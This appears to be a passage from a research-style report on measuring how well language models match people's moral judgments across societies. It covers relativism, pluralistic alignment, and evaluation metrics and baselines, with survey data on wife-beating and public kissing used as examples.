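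The result reversed for one-off games and choices between lotteries, where people stay closer to what theory recommends. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models to predict the behaviour people endorse, which is not always how they behave. Their evidence comes from games, and nobody has shown the same effect in moral surveys. The finding still gives developers a reason to test a model's descriptions separately from its judgments.

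### Universalism, relativism and survey data

Moral universalism is the view that moral judgments are true or false for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised 2026) calls this view objectivism and distinguishes two kinds of relativism. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies have deep and widespread moral disagreements, and that these matter more than their agreements. Metaethical relativism is the claim that a moral judgment is true or justified only relative to a group's standards, so "polygamy is wrong" could be true in one society and false in another.

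Surveys can provide evidence about whether cultures disagree on moral questions, but they can't establish whether moral truth itself varies by culture. Two societies may disagree because one has its facts wrong, as in the dispute over what eating fish does to a widow. Universalists think most moral disagreements involve a mistake of fact or logic, often encouraged by prejudice or self-interest. Even if no argument could settle a disagreement, we might conclude that nobody knows the answer rather than that both sides are right. Widespread agreement doesn't prove universalism either, since a whole population can share a mistake. Many Americans once accepted slavery, and few people now think their agreement made it right.

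Relativists, too, need more than a survey to find the correct answer. They first have to say whether a society's morality is what its members currently believe or what their most basic standards imply. If it is the latter, most members can be wrong about their own morality. A society that prizes protecting the weak might have to condemn wife-beating by its own standards, even if most members accept it in a survey. Relativists also have to say which group counts, because people who share a person's religion and people who share their nationality may hold opposite views on abortion.

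They must also choose between the standards of the person being judged and those of the person judging. If the husband's standards apply, a model should judge a Guinean husband as most Guineans would. If the judge's standards apply, it is unclear whose the model should use, because it belongs to no society. It could use its developer's or its user's, but these may conflict.

Relativism does not by itself require us to tolerate other societies' customs. If moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in some and false in others. The relativist philosopher David Wong supports tolerance with a separate principle, that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. This is a reason not to impose one country's views about public kissing on another. The principle also applies to a husband who hits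 his wife, because he is interfering with her and would have to justify the blow to her.

### A shared core with room for custom

Some philosophers combine the two views. David Copp argues that the right moral code for a society is the one it would be rational for that society to choose. The rational choice depends partly on the society's own values but mostly on basic needs that all societies share, so every justified code would protect things like physical survival and self-respect. Philippa Foot similarly argued that human nature makes some moral judgments true everywhere, while others depend on local standards.

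A model built on this view would condemn hitting a wife in every country and leave public kissing to local custom. How much a kiss bothers passers-by depends largely on what they are used to, so custom helps determine whether it is inconsiderate. A blow hurts whatever the local custom, which is a good reason to treat the two differently. The shared core would also limit how a community may enforce its customs, so a town could reasonably regard kissing in the street as indecent but could not justify beating a couple for it.

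It is hard to decide who should draw the line, and where. Drawing it at harm is not neutral, because Haidt and his colleagues found that many people think some acts are wrong even though they see them as harmless. Calling public kissing a matter of custom, for example, rejects the view of someone who thinks it is a sin. Drawing the line at consensus would avoid this problem but put wife-beating outside the core, because majorities in eight of Afrobarometer's 39 countries accept physical discipline of wives in some circumstances. So the core has to rest on a moral argument about harm, which people can reject.

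In practice, AI companies decide which moral judgments a model should match. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, argues that the company's own judgments often enter through its choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. The study uses the term "moral compression" for turning varied disagreements into a portable principle, score or ordered list that developers can use in training. Developers can do all this without consulting people in countries such as Guinea, whose moral judgments may differ from their own.

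### Offering several views

Another approach is to avoid choosing one moral view for everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could do this. The first is named after the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.

| Form of pluralism | What the model does | A husband hits his wife | A couple kisses in the street |
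|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Includes the husband's defenders, unless someone rules their view unreasonable | Explains why some people see affection and others see indecency |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as the population does | Tells about two in three Guinean users that he can be justified | Approves for some users and disapproves for others |
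| Steerable | Takes whichever perspective the user requests | Argues for the husband if asked to | Answers as a conservative villager or a city student would |

All three work fairly well for the kiss and badly for the blow. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They suggest that developers could poll people and set a minimum level of support. By Afrobarometer's figures, accepting physical discipline would count as reasonable in 34 of the 39 countries with a 10% minimum, in 22 with a 25% minimum, and in eight with a 50% minimum. No threshold is obviously correct, and none measures whether the view is defensible.

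Sorensen and colleagues allow for extra restrictions, such as safety rules, which could exclude the husband's defenders. But the developer would then be deciding which views to exclude, as under the shared core. They also warn of false balance, where a model presents a poorly supported view as equal to a strong one. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, which would help with a fringe view but would make the case for hitting look stronger in Guinea.

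Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. It makes less sense for advice, because each user sees only one answer and does not learn that another user got the opposite one. It also requires someone to choose the population, and a chatbot with users worldwide has no obvious one. Current training methods may also fail to produce it. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' and people's answers to international opinion questions, where 0 means identical. After post-training, the distance for a small version of Google's Gemma rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan and from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States.

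Steering is the most useful of the three for someone who already knows which perspective they need. If a traveller asks how people in Rabat would react to a kiss, a model that gives its own view has not answered the question. But a husband could also ask for whichever perspective excuses him. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may need to disallow some perspectives, and that the selection could be subjective or arbitrary.

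Developers could combine the approaches. A model could present a range of views on kissing, describe local opinion about wife-beating when asked, and never recommend hitting anyone. Researchers have begun to train models to present a range of views. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) consulted several models that represented different communities and used another to summarise their answers, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained one small model to do this alone.

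### Judging the reasons

A third position is that agreement should not be the standard. Snoswell and colleagues argue that moral questions have no definitive answers outside extreme cases, because reasonable people can disagree about most of the complex ones. Yet their survey of 69 papers found that researchers compared models with some reference answer in 52 of them, and checked whether a verdict fell within acceptable bounds in only 10.

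They also argue that there is no neutral way to combine people's judgments into one answer. Different methods give different results, and the combined judgments can contradict one another even when each person is consistent. Suppose three neighbours agree that a kiss in their street is wrong if and only if two things are true: it would upset people, and upsetting them is enough to make it wrong. The first neighbour believes both, the second believes only that it would upset people, and the third believes only that upsetting them is enough. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also concludes that the kiss isn't wrong.

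| | Would it upset people? | Is that enough to make it wrong? | Is the kiss wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbour B | Yes | No | No |
| Neighbour C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each neighbour's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model trained to match the majority on all three questions would learn to give inconsistent answers.

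Snoswell and colleagues propose that models should be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect one another to be. In their view, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. People can predict and trust such an agent even when they disagree with it. The proposal would also let users and communities steer a model, but only within commonsense limits.

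Under this standard, two models could give opposite verdicts on public kissing and both do well. One verdict might be based on respect for the neighbours' feelings and the other on the fact that neighbours can look away, but each model would need to apply its reason consistently, for example to couples of every age. The standard would be harder to meet for a model that excused the husband. It would need to justify hitting someone for being displeasing, and then excuse a wife who hits her husband for the same reason, which most defenders of the custom would probably not accept.

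Under this standard, someone must still decide which verdicts are acceptable and which reasons are adequate. A defender of the custom could reply that husbands and wives have different roles, so the cases are not alike. Rejecting this reply takes a moral argument for the equality of husbands and wives, because a demand for consistency alone does not answer it. The advantage of judging reasons is that evaluators have to state such arguments openly, whereas a majority label leaves them unstated.

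Models can match people's verdicts for different reasons, so comparing verdicts alone misses these differences. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found the same problem in decisions made for organisations. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how faithfully they followed the organisation's own way of deciding.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared the moral reasoning of six leading models with that of ordinary people and professional philosophers. It tested five skills: noticing morally relevant features, weighing them, connecting them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgment and recognising when information is missing. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on the usual short stories, but when the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at finding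 them.

A model that condemns wife-beating whenever a researcher asks about it could still miss abuse that a user mentions in passing. For example, a woman asking about her marriage may write three paragraphs about money and her in-laws and mention in half a sentence that her husband slapped her.

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of morally relevant considerations), according to UAB Reporter, the news site of co-author Joshua May's university. They recommend testing models on new questions they can't have memorised, and repeating the tests with different wording and formats. They also recommend varying both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week should make no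 difference.

The group thinks that even a clever test can't solve the problem of differences between cultures. It suggests a global initiative to develop "culturally specific evaluations of moral competence". These would improve on tests written by English speakers, but the people writing them would still have to choose which judgments a model should match. In Guinea, many people would consider a wife's disobedience relevant when judging her husband's treatment of her. A local test could reward a model for knowing this, for agreeing with it, or for rejecting it with good reasons. Rewarding agreement would train models to excuse the husband.

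### National averages and individual people

Models that understate the differences between societies serve people with unusual norms poorly. A visitor who gets the same advice about kissing for Stockholm and Kuwait City could get into serious trouble. Making models attend more to nationality could help, but it risks stereotyping individuals. Sorensen and colleagues mention both stereotyping and "flattening" as dangers of steering a model towards a broadly defined group.

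In Afrobarometer's figures, a national average reveals little about an individual. A model that guesses that every respondent calls physical discipline "never" justified will be wrong for about 31% of people, weighting every country equally. A model that guesses each country's majority view will still be wrong for about 27%. The share of people who don't answer "never" ranges from 3% to 67% across countries, but differences between countries account for only about 15% of the variation between individuals. A model therefore needs the national figures to describe a country, but it should rarely assume that a user holds the majority view.

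Gender, schooling and age are no better guides to a person's view. Women were only slightly less likely than men to accept physical discipline (28% against 33%), and in Ethiopia, Namibia and Niger they were more likely to. Among people with no formal schooling, 57% said "never", compared with 70% to 73% of those with more schooling. Young people were slightly more accepting than the oldest. A model that assumed a young, urban Nigerien woman opposed physical discipline would also be stereotyping her.

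Minorities within a country are worst off when a model treats the majority as the whole culture. Sorensen and colleagues describe a way to make the treatment of minorities explicit, which is to have a jury of people rate each possible reply and then combine the ratings with a formula:

w = [(j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) ÷ n]^(1/(1−α))

Here j₁ to jₙ are the jurors' ratings, and α sets how much weight goes to the least satisfied jurors. When α is 0, the result is the ordinary average, and when α is 1, it is the geometric mean (the nth root of the ratings multiplied together). As α grows, low ratings count for more, until only the lowest one matters.

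Suppose ten Guineans rate two replies, "yes" and "no", to the question of whether a man may hit his wife for disobeying him. Seven rate "yes" 8 out of 10 and "no" 4. The other three rate "yes" 1 and "no" 9.

| Rule | "Yes" | "No" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 5.9 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.3 | 5.1 | No |
| Lowest rating (very large α) | 1 | 4 | No |

The ratings are the same in every row, so the choice of α decides whether the model excuses the husband. But giving the most weight to the least satisfied juror won't always protect the vulnerable. A juror who was furious about any public kissing could veto a reply that every other juror liked. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that existing accounts of pluralism say too little about how power and social position shape the values people express, and that a system should not give weight to every preference.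 Wives have the most at stake in judgments about wife-beating, and some may not feel free to tell an interviewer what they think.

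## How should an evaluator measure the gap?

After deciding whose judgments a model should match, an evaluator has to design a test, and a careless design can hide a large gap or create one. The same model can look almost perfect or very poor depending on which acts the test covers, how the question presents the possible answers, and what the evaluator calculates from the model's answers. Research on culture usually aims to measure how well a model estimates the average judgment in each of several societies.

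### Choosing acts and people

Evaluators should sort acts by surveying people, because their own sense of what is obvious can mislead them. Many would call wife-beating a clear harm without checking, although most Guineans accept it in some circumstances. Two figures are enough to sort most acts: how far people within each society agree, and how far apart the societies are. An evaluator might use these cut-offs:

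| Kind of case | Within societies | Between societies |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-harm | At least 90% condemn the act in every society | Follows from the first condition |
| Contested | Under 70% take the majority side in a typical society | Any difference |
| Culturally variable | Any level of agreement | Shares differ by 30 points or more |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, so the evaluator should fix them before testing any model and check that slightly different ones lead to the same conclusions. An act that is both contested and culturally variable, such as casual sex, should count in both groups. The survey figures don't measure whether an act has a victim, so the evaluator has to remove acts such as suicide from the clear harms by hand.

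It is safer to use one half of the respondents to sort the acts by how much societies differ on them, and the other half to score the model. Some acts look unusually variable only because a few societies' averages came out high or low by chance. If an evaluator uses the same answers to pick out the variable acts and to measure how much they vary, chance inflates the measured differences between societies, and the model will seem to understate them more than it does.

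The acts also need to cover many subjects. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism, then regrouped them using only some of the six. With very few dimensions, the new groups matched the full grouping little better than chance, both in the human data and in models' answers. A model that matches a country on sexual morality may therefore differ widely from it on bribery or revenge.

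Ten questions about one behaviour are not ten independent tests. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports a 95% interval for GPT-5's compression ratio of 0.42 to 0.57 when it treats the 150 scenarios as separate, and 0.38 to 0.62 when it resamples whole behaviours. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because scenarios about the same behaviour, such as the ten about kissing, rise or fall together.

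The number of people needed depends on how small a difference between societies the test has to detect. The Global Study of Everyday Norms has noticeable sampling error because a typical average rests on only about 54 ratings. The European Social Survey, which draws random samples of the population in 30 countries, is much more precise. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) used 685 of the survey's respondents per country and found that country averages from two random halves of the sample correlated at 0.98 on the typical question.

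### Four measures

Let h be the average rating that people in one society gave an act, and m the model's estimate of that average. The measures are:

- Mean absolute error = the average of |m − h|
- Level offset = the average of (m − h)
- Cross-society correlation, r = Σ(m − m̄)(h − h̄) ÷ √[Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²]
- Compression ratio, C = standard deviation of m ÷ standard deviation of h

Here Σ sums over societies, and m̄ and h̄ are the averages over societies. An evaluator can average the errors over all acts in one society or over all societies for one act. The correlation and the compression ratio compare societies, so the evaluator calculates them separately for each act and then averages the results.

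The level offset shows whether a model is generally too strict or too lenient. If a model rates every act half a point too low, its offset is −0.5, and subtracting the offset from each difference before averaging leaves no error. Reporting the error before and after this subtraction distinguishes a model that uses the scale differently from one that misjudges particular acts.

Multiplying r by C gives a slope, the change in the model's estimate for each extra point in the survey. With r = 0.5 and C = 0.4, a society that rates an act one point higher than another will get an estimate only 0.2 points higher on average. The slope is the most useful single figure for someone who wants to know how much of a real cultural difference will appear in the estimates users see.

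### A worked example

Suppose people in societies A, B and C rate three acts from 0 (never acceptable) to 10 (always acceptable), and a model estimates each society's average rating for each act.

| Act | A: survey → model | B: survey → model | C: survey → model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a stranger for fun | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Flirting on a bus | 2 → 4.5 | 4 → 4 | 6 → 3.5 |
| Talking in a restaurant | 7 → 8.5 | 8 → 8 | 9 → 7.5 |

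The model ranks the societies in reverse order on both acts that they judge differently. It estimates that Society A, the strictest, is the most relaxed. Yet the pooled correlation over all nine pairs of act and society is 0.92, because the model rates hitting low, flirting in the middle and talking high.

A program that ignores the societies does better. It gives each act its survey average, which is 0 for hitting, 4 for flirting and 8 for talking.

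| Measure | Model | Act averages |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Cross-society correlation, flirting | −1 | Undefined |
| Cross-society correlation, talking | −1 | Undefined |
| Compression ratio, flirting | 0.25 | 0 |
| Compression ratio, talking | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error, hitting | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error, flirting | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Mean absolute error, talking | 1.00 | 0.67 |

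The level offset averages to zero overall because the model is 1.33 points too lenient in society A and 1.33 points too strict in society C. The evaluator would need to calculate it separately for each society to see the problem.

The baseline scores so well because most of the variation in the survey comes from differences between acts. The squared distances of the nine survey ratings from their overall average add up to 106. Differences between the acts' averages account for 96 of that, and differences between societies account for the other 10. The baseline's pooled correlation is always the square root of the share that comes from differences between acts, here √(96 ÷ 106) = 0.95. An evaluator can therefore calculate the score to beat from the survey alone.

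A pooled correlation can also understate how well a model compares societies. Suppose another model estimates 0, 0, 0 for hitting, 6, 7, 8 for flirting and 3, 4, 5 for talking. It ranks the societies perfectly on flirting and talking but badly misjudges how acceptable each act is. Its pooled correlation is 0.59, far below that of the model that ranked the societies in reverse.

An evaluator can keep a single figure by subtracting each act's survey average from both the ratings and the estimates, then correlating what remains. For the first model this gives −0.95, which accurately reflects its failure. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) uses this method to test predictions of individual people's answers, but reports the squared correlation. Squaring would turn −0.95 into 0.90 and make a perfectly reversed ranking look like a success, so an evaluator comparing societies should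 keep the sign.

A stricter baseline would predict each society's rating from the average of the others, since a model has no access to the society's own survey result. This is fair for measuring error but not for correlation. Leaving out a society with an above-average rating lowers the average, so within any one act the baseline's predictions correlate at exactly −1 with the survey ratings. With three societies, the baseline's errors are also 50% larger than they would be if the average included every society. With 50 or more, the effect on error is negligible.

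### What this means for published results

The problem in the worked example also occurs in practice. Wang gave two small open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, descriptions of real European respondents and had the models answer 42 survey questions as those people. When Qwen answered in the first person, its correlation with the country averages was 0.82 pooled across questions, but the median for individual questions was 0.44. The correlation was negative on 11 of the 42 questions, and lowest, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Pooling also inflated the correlation because the questions used scales of different lengths, so the model could score well by giving bigger numbers on longer scales.

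Wang also built a baseline without a language model, predicting each country's result from the average of its regional neighbours. The median correlation for a question rose to 0.55, and the typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.056, compared with 0.180 for the model. The baseline was closer to the true level on 41 of the 42 questions. It needs survey results from the neighbours, so a model might still be useful on a question that no survey has asked. An evaluator has to include such a baseline to learn whether the model improves on it.

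Ahn and colleagues found the same weakness in studies that use models to stand in for individual survey respondents. In all four datasets they examined, predicting that everyone would give the average answer beat the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on 0-to-100 accuracy scales. Of the 52 studies they reviewed that had applied such model predictions, only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers over several questions, and none of the six reported the average-answer baseline.

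Some of the best-known figures on moral judgments across countries do not show how well models grasp cultural differences. *EvalMORAAL*, by Mohammadi and colleagues, reports pooled correlations of up to 0.90, but no correlations within acts and no baseline that predicts each act's average rating for every country. That baseline would also reach 0.90 if 81% of the variation in the survey lay between acts (0.90² = 0.81). The paper does not report that share, which could be well below 81% because countries differ greatly on acts such as homosexuality. In that case, the best models must have learned something about particular countries.

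An evaluator comparing regions should also calculate the baseline separately for each region, because the baseline tends to score higher where ratings vary more from act to act.

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi and colleagues looked more directly at differences between countries by comparing how much countries vary on each act in the survey with how much they vary in the models' scores. On the World Values Survey, these two measures had a weak negative correlation for every model. In the scores from versions of Qwen and BLOOM, homosexuality was even among the acts on which countries agreed most. The models tested were different from the best ones in *EvalMORAAL* and generally weaker, so the result doesn't show what the stronger models learned, but the analysis is easy to repeat on any set of scores.

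Rescaling a model's scores can also distort the measured gap. Mohammadi and colleagues scored models by comparing the probabilities of opposite sentences, then rescaled each model's scores so that the lowest became −1 and the highest became 1. This leaves correlations unchanged, but it makes the error and the compression ratio depend on the model's two most extreme answers. To measure either, researchers need the model's estimates on the survey's own scale.

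### Acts on which societies hardly differ

In the worked example, the survey and the model both rate hitting a stranger 0 in every society. The correlation formula then divides zero by zero, so the correlation is undefined, as is the compression ratio. This happens in real data too. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave one everyday scenario the same rating in all 90 societies. They scored its correlation as zero in one analysis, and their method for correcting noise leaves such scenarios out. The choice can change the average considerably. In the worked example, the average cross-society correlation is −1 if the evaluator leaves out hitting and −0.67 if hitting counts as zero, even though the model's ratings for hitting match the survey exactly.

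Tiny differences between societies cause more trouble than no differences, because they produce a correlation that looks meaningful. Suppose the survey averages for hitting in three societies are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the model estimates exactly those values, so the correlation is 1. If people's views stay the same but a second survey happens to give 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the same model estimates now have a correlation of −0.5, while the mean absolute error rises only from 0 to 0.07.

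Evaluators should therefore judge clear cases by error. The test set needs acts that everyone accepts, such as helping up someone who has fallen, as well as acts that everyone condemns. Otherwise a program that answers 0 to everything will look perfect. The average error can also hide a serious mistake. A model that is off by 0.1 on each of 100 clear harms has the same mean absolute error as one that gets 99 exactly right and rates the last one fully acceptable. Evaluators should therefore report the number of large misses, and list them, alongside the average.

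### Allowing for sampling noise

A survey reaches only some of a society's members, so its average differs by chance from the average for the whole society. To estimate how much, the evaluator splits each society's respondents at random into two halves, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across societies for each act. If the halves agree closely, the survey is reliable.

Each half has only half the people, so this correlation understates the reliability of the full sample. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

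R = k × r₁₂ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r₁₂]

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the halves, and k is the size of the full sample divided by the size of each half, so k = 2 for people. If the halves correlate at 0.68, R is 1.36 ÷ 1.68 = 0.81. The noise ceiling is the square root of R, here 0.90. Even a model that gave every society's true average would be expected to correlate with the survey at only about 0.90.

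The same method works for the model. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked each question five times, correlated the average of two answers with the average of two others, and projected the result to five answers, so k = 2.5. The corrected correlation is then

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(R for people × R for the model)

If the observed correlation is 0.36, the survey reliability 0.81 and the model reliability 0.64, the corrected correlation is 0.36 ÷ √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.36 ÷ 0.72 = 0.50.

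An evaluator can always reasonably correct for noise in the survey, because the model doesn't cause it. Correcting for noise in the model's answers makes sense when studying what the model has learned, but not when measuring what users receive, since a user who asks once gets one noisy answer.

Survey noise matters most for acts that societies judge alike. Suppose 50 people in each society rate an act, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1. The sampling variance of each society's average is 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02. If the true averages differ between societies with a standard deviation of only 0.1, their variance is 0.01. The survey's reliability is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.02), or one third, and the ceiling on a model's correlation with the survey is the square root of that, 0.58. For flirting, with a standard deviation of 2 both within and between societies, the ceiling is 0.99. Dividing by a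 very low ceiling can make a trivial correlation look impressive, so evaluators should set a minimum reliability in advance and report how many acts fell below it.

Sampling error in the survey also lowers the compression ratio, because it makes societies look further apart. To correct for this, the evaluator should replace the survey's standard deviation with the square root of the covariance between the two halves, which keeps only the differences that both halves share. Random variation in the model's answers raises the ratio, so averaging fewer answers makes the model seem to understate cultural differences less. On a subset of the everyday scenarios, GPT-5.4's compression ratio was 0.53 when Eriksson and his colleagues averaged five answers and about 0.64 when they averaged two.

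Splitting the sample corrects only for chance, not for careless answers or unrepresentative respondents, which affect both halves alike.

Tests of how well a model predicts individual people's answers need another kind of ceiling, because people change their answers. Ahn and colleagues used a survey that asked the same people some questions twice, about four weeks apart. They estimated that 61% of the variation in how people differ from the average answer was stable, so no model could be expected to explain more than that. The language model they tested explained about 5%, which means about three fifths of the variation it missed was stable.

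### Comparing models with people

A correlation of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do. Researchers can choose among several baselines, and each measures something different.

| Baseline | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| The act's average over all societies | The model has learned something about particular societies |
| The average of neighbouring societies | It has learned more than regional patterns |
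| People's own ratings of the act | It is closer to the average than a typical person's opinion is |
| Members' predictions of their own society's average | It estimates local opinion better than a local does |
| Outsiders' predictions of that average | It is a better guide than a foreigner |

Most comparisons so far, including Strimling and colleagues' American study, use people's own ratings, which is unfair because only the models have to predict the average. Asking members of a society to predict its average rating would remove this unfairness. Predictions by outsiders would be the most relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or a well-travelled friend. No one seems to have published either kind of prediction for a large set of moral judgments in many societies.

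Studies of political groups suggest that members would not always be the best at predicting their own group's moral views. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* asked people to estimate the moral concerns of a typical liberal and a typical conservative, then compared the estimates with the groups' real answers. Liberals overestimated how much liberals care about harm and fairness by 0.40 standard deviations on average, while conservatives underestimated it by only 0.08. Liberals and conservatives both overestimated the typical conservative's concern with loyalty, authority and purity by more than moderates did.

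*Thinking you're different matters more for belonging than being different* describes earlier findings that people misjudge the typical values of their own city and country as well as those of other countries, partly because they rely on the people they happen to know. Guessers can also agree without being accurate. Wang cites evidence that people share the same ideas of what various nationalities are like, although those ideas don't match how the nationalities describe themselves. A test should therefore score human predictions against survey averages, just as it scores the model's.

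The model and the people must also answer under the same conditions. If the model can answer 3.72, people should be able to use decimals, or the evaluator should round the model's answers. An average of five model answers is less noisy than one person's guess, so the evaluator should compare it with the average of five people's guesses, and compare a single model answer with a single person's guess.

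### Averages, majority labels and full distributions

Majority labels measure cultural differences poorly. If 60% of people in one society call a public kiss wrong, 75% in another and 95% in a third, the label is "wrong" in all three. A model could get full marks without learning anything about the 35-point difference. Labels are adequate for clear harms, where nearly everyone agrees, but for other acts an evaluator needs at least the share of people on each side.

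Comparing average ratings shows how societies differ but misses disagreement within each one. Suppose half the people in a society rate an act 1 and half rate it 9, and the model gives every simulated person a 5. The averages match exactly, but the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is 4 points. This measure suits rating scales because it treats a 5 as closer to a 6 than to a 10.

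Other measures use the probability a model gives to each answer. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer a person chose. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the person's answer, counting the chosen answer as 1 and the others as 0. Lower is better for both. These scores distinguish models that would tie if scored against the majority label. If 52% of people call an act wrong, a model that gives "wrong" a probability of 99% has an average log loss of 2.22 and an average Brier score of 0.94, while a model that gives it 52% scores 0.69 and 0.50.

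These scores also need a baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares four models with a simple lookup based on respondents' demographic details. On an American survey, the models' log loss was 0.84 to 1.03, against 0.81 for the lookup. The models did much worse on the World Values Survey, where their accuracy in predicting individuals' answers was 14 to 22 percentage points below the lookup's. Part of the problem is that models' answers vary too little. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), a model's answers for a country were much more concentrated than its residents' answers.

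The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compares four small models' answers to 143 World Values Survey questions with those of people in six countries. It uses the squared difference between averages and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions and rises sharply when a model rules out answers that people give. When Llama 3's answers were sampled instead of always taking the most likely one, the squared difference from Americans' averages fell from 0.098 to 0.073, but the divergence rose from 1.71 to 2.99. The two measures therefore favor opposite ways of running the test.

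Libovický makes these numbers easier to interpret by also calculating them between countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average squared difference is 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering and sampled its answers was 0.022 from Americans, about as close as another Western country. When the same model reasoned but always gave its most likely answer, it was 0.188 from Americans, further than Iranians are.

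Libovický also checked whether answers to different questions correlate as they do in people. For example, people who think religion should play a larger role in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, for people and for repeated runs of each model, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. Between countries, this distance was 0.64 to 0.95. For the Mistral setup that had best matched Americans' averages, it was 1.62, because its answers were too strongly correlated. This matters more for using simulated people in place of real ones than for estimating national averages.

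### Wording, option order and response format

The order and scale of a survey's answer options affect models more than they should. Khan and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They listed the answers from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and had the models reply with either a number or the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data, so an evaluator could mistake an effect of format for a difference between countries.

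A shift that affects every society equally would change a model's level offset but not its ranking of societies. Wang found that format can also reverse the ranking. Of the 11 questions on which Qwen ranked countries in reverse order, ten were ones where a higher number meant less of what the question asked about. Wang had given the model only the range of numbers, such as 1 to 5, and adding the country's name had generally made the ranking worse. When he named the two ends of the scale in words, adding the country's name improved the ranking on eight of ten such questions. The result also held in Llama, but both models are small, and larger ones may make this mistake less often. The survey's respondents heard the full question and saw a labelled card, so the fairest test gives the model the same information.

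Leaving out a neutral answer can make a model appear to have a preference it lacks. Other researchers had made GPT-4o choose which lives to save and reported that it values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a four-point scale with no neutral option and again found a ranking of countries. When they used a five-point scale with a "no preference" option, the model chose that option every time. But a neutral option can also let a model avoid stating a preference it does have. Reporting both results shows how much the finding depends on the format.

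Yes/no questions also introduce bias. A model that says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?", but many do not. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the causes of this inconsistency by independently varying the question, the order of the answers and their labels. He put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 1.35 million trials, and measured each bias on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

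With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a combined bias of 0.91 towards the word "no" and the option printed last. Changing the wording and order would expose and cancel this bias. The smaller model GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on yes/no questions. But when Huang replaced yes and no with the labels A and B, Luna favoured whichever answer affirmed the question, with a pull of 0.42. Reversing only the question and the order of the answers would therefore have revealed Sonnet's bias but missed Luna's. Asking the models to reason changed the biases but did not remove them.

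Graded ratings were much steadier. When Huang asked for ratings of each course of action in 24 equivalent ways, the ratings differed by only 0.10 to 0.21. Letting the model answer freely and having a second model record its choice also worked well. Recording models from two companies agreed 99.3% of the time, and the results correlated with the graded ratings at a median of 0.87. Free answers are harder to classify when the possible verdicts are less distinct, as in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit disputes.

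To tell whether a change of wording matters, an evaluator has to know how much the results vary between identical runs. In Wang's study, two such runs differed by 0.06 in the typical question's cross-country correlation, so he ignored smaller effects. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling discovered that their main prompt lacked a space before each scenario, so the models had received phrases like "appropriateness ofargue at a party". When they restored the space for 26 societies and 120 scenarios, the average cross-society correlations changed by at most 0.02, about as much as they differed between repetitions of the faulty prompt.

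Reporting only the prompt that gives the best score would be as misleading as reporting only the worst. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers file their plans before collecting data, as psychologists often do. They also recommend red-teaming, in which someone deliberately tries to overturn the result by changing the method.

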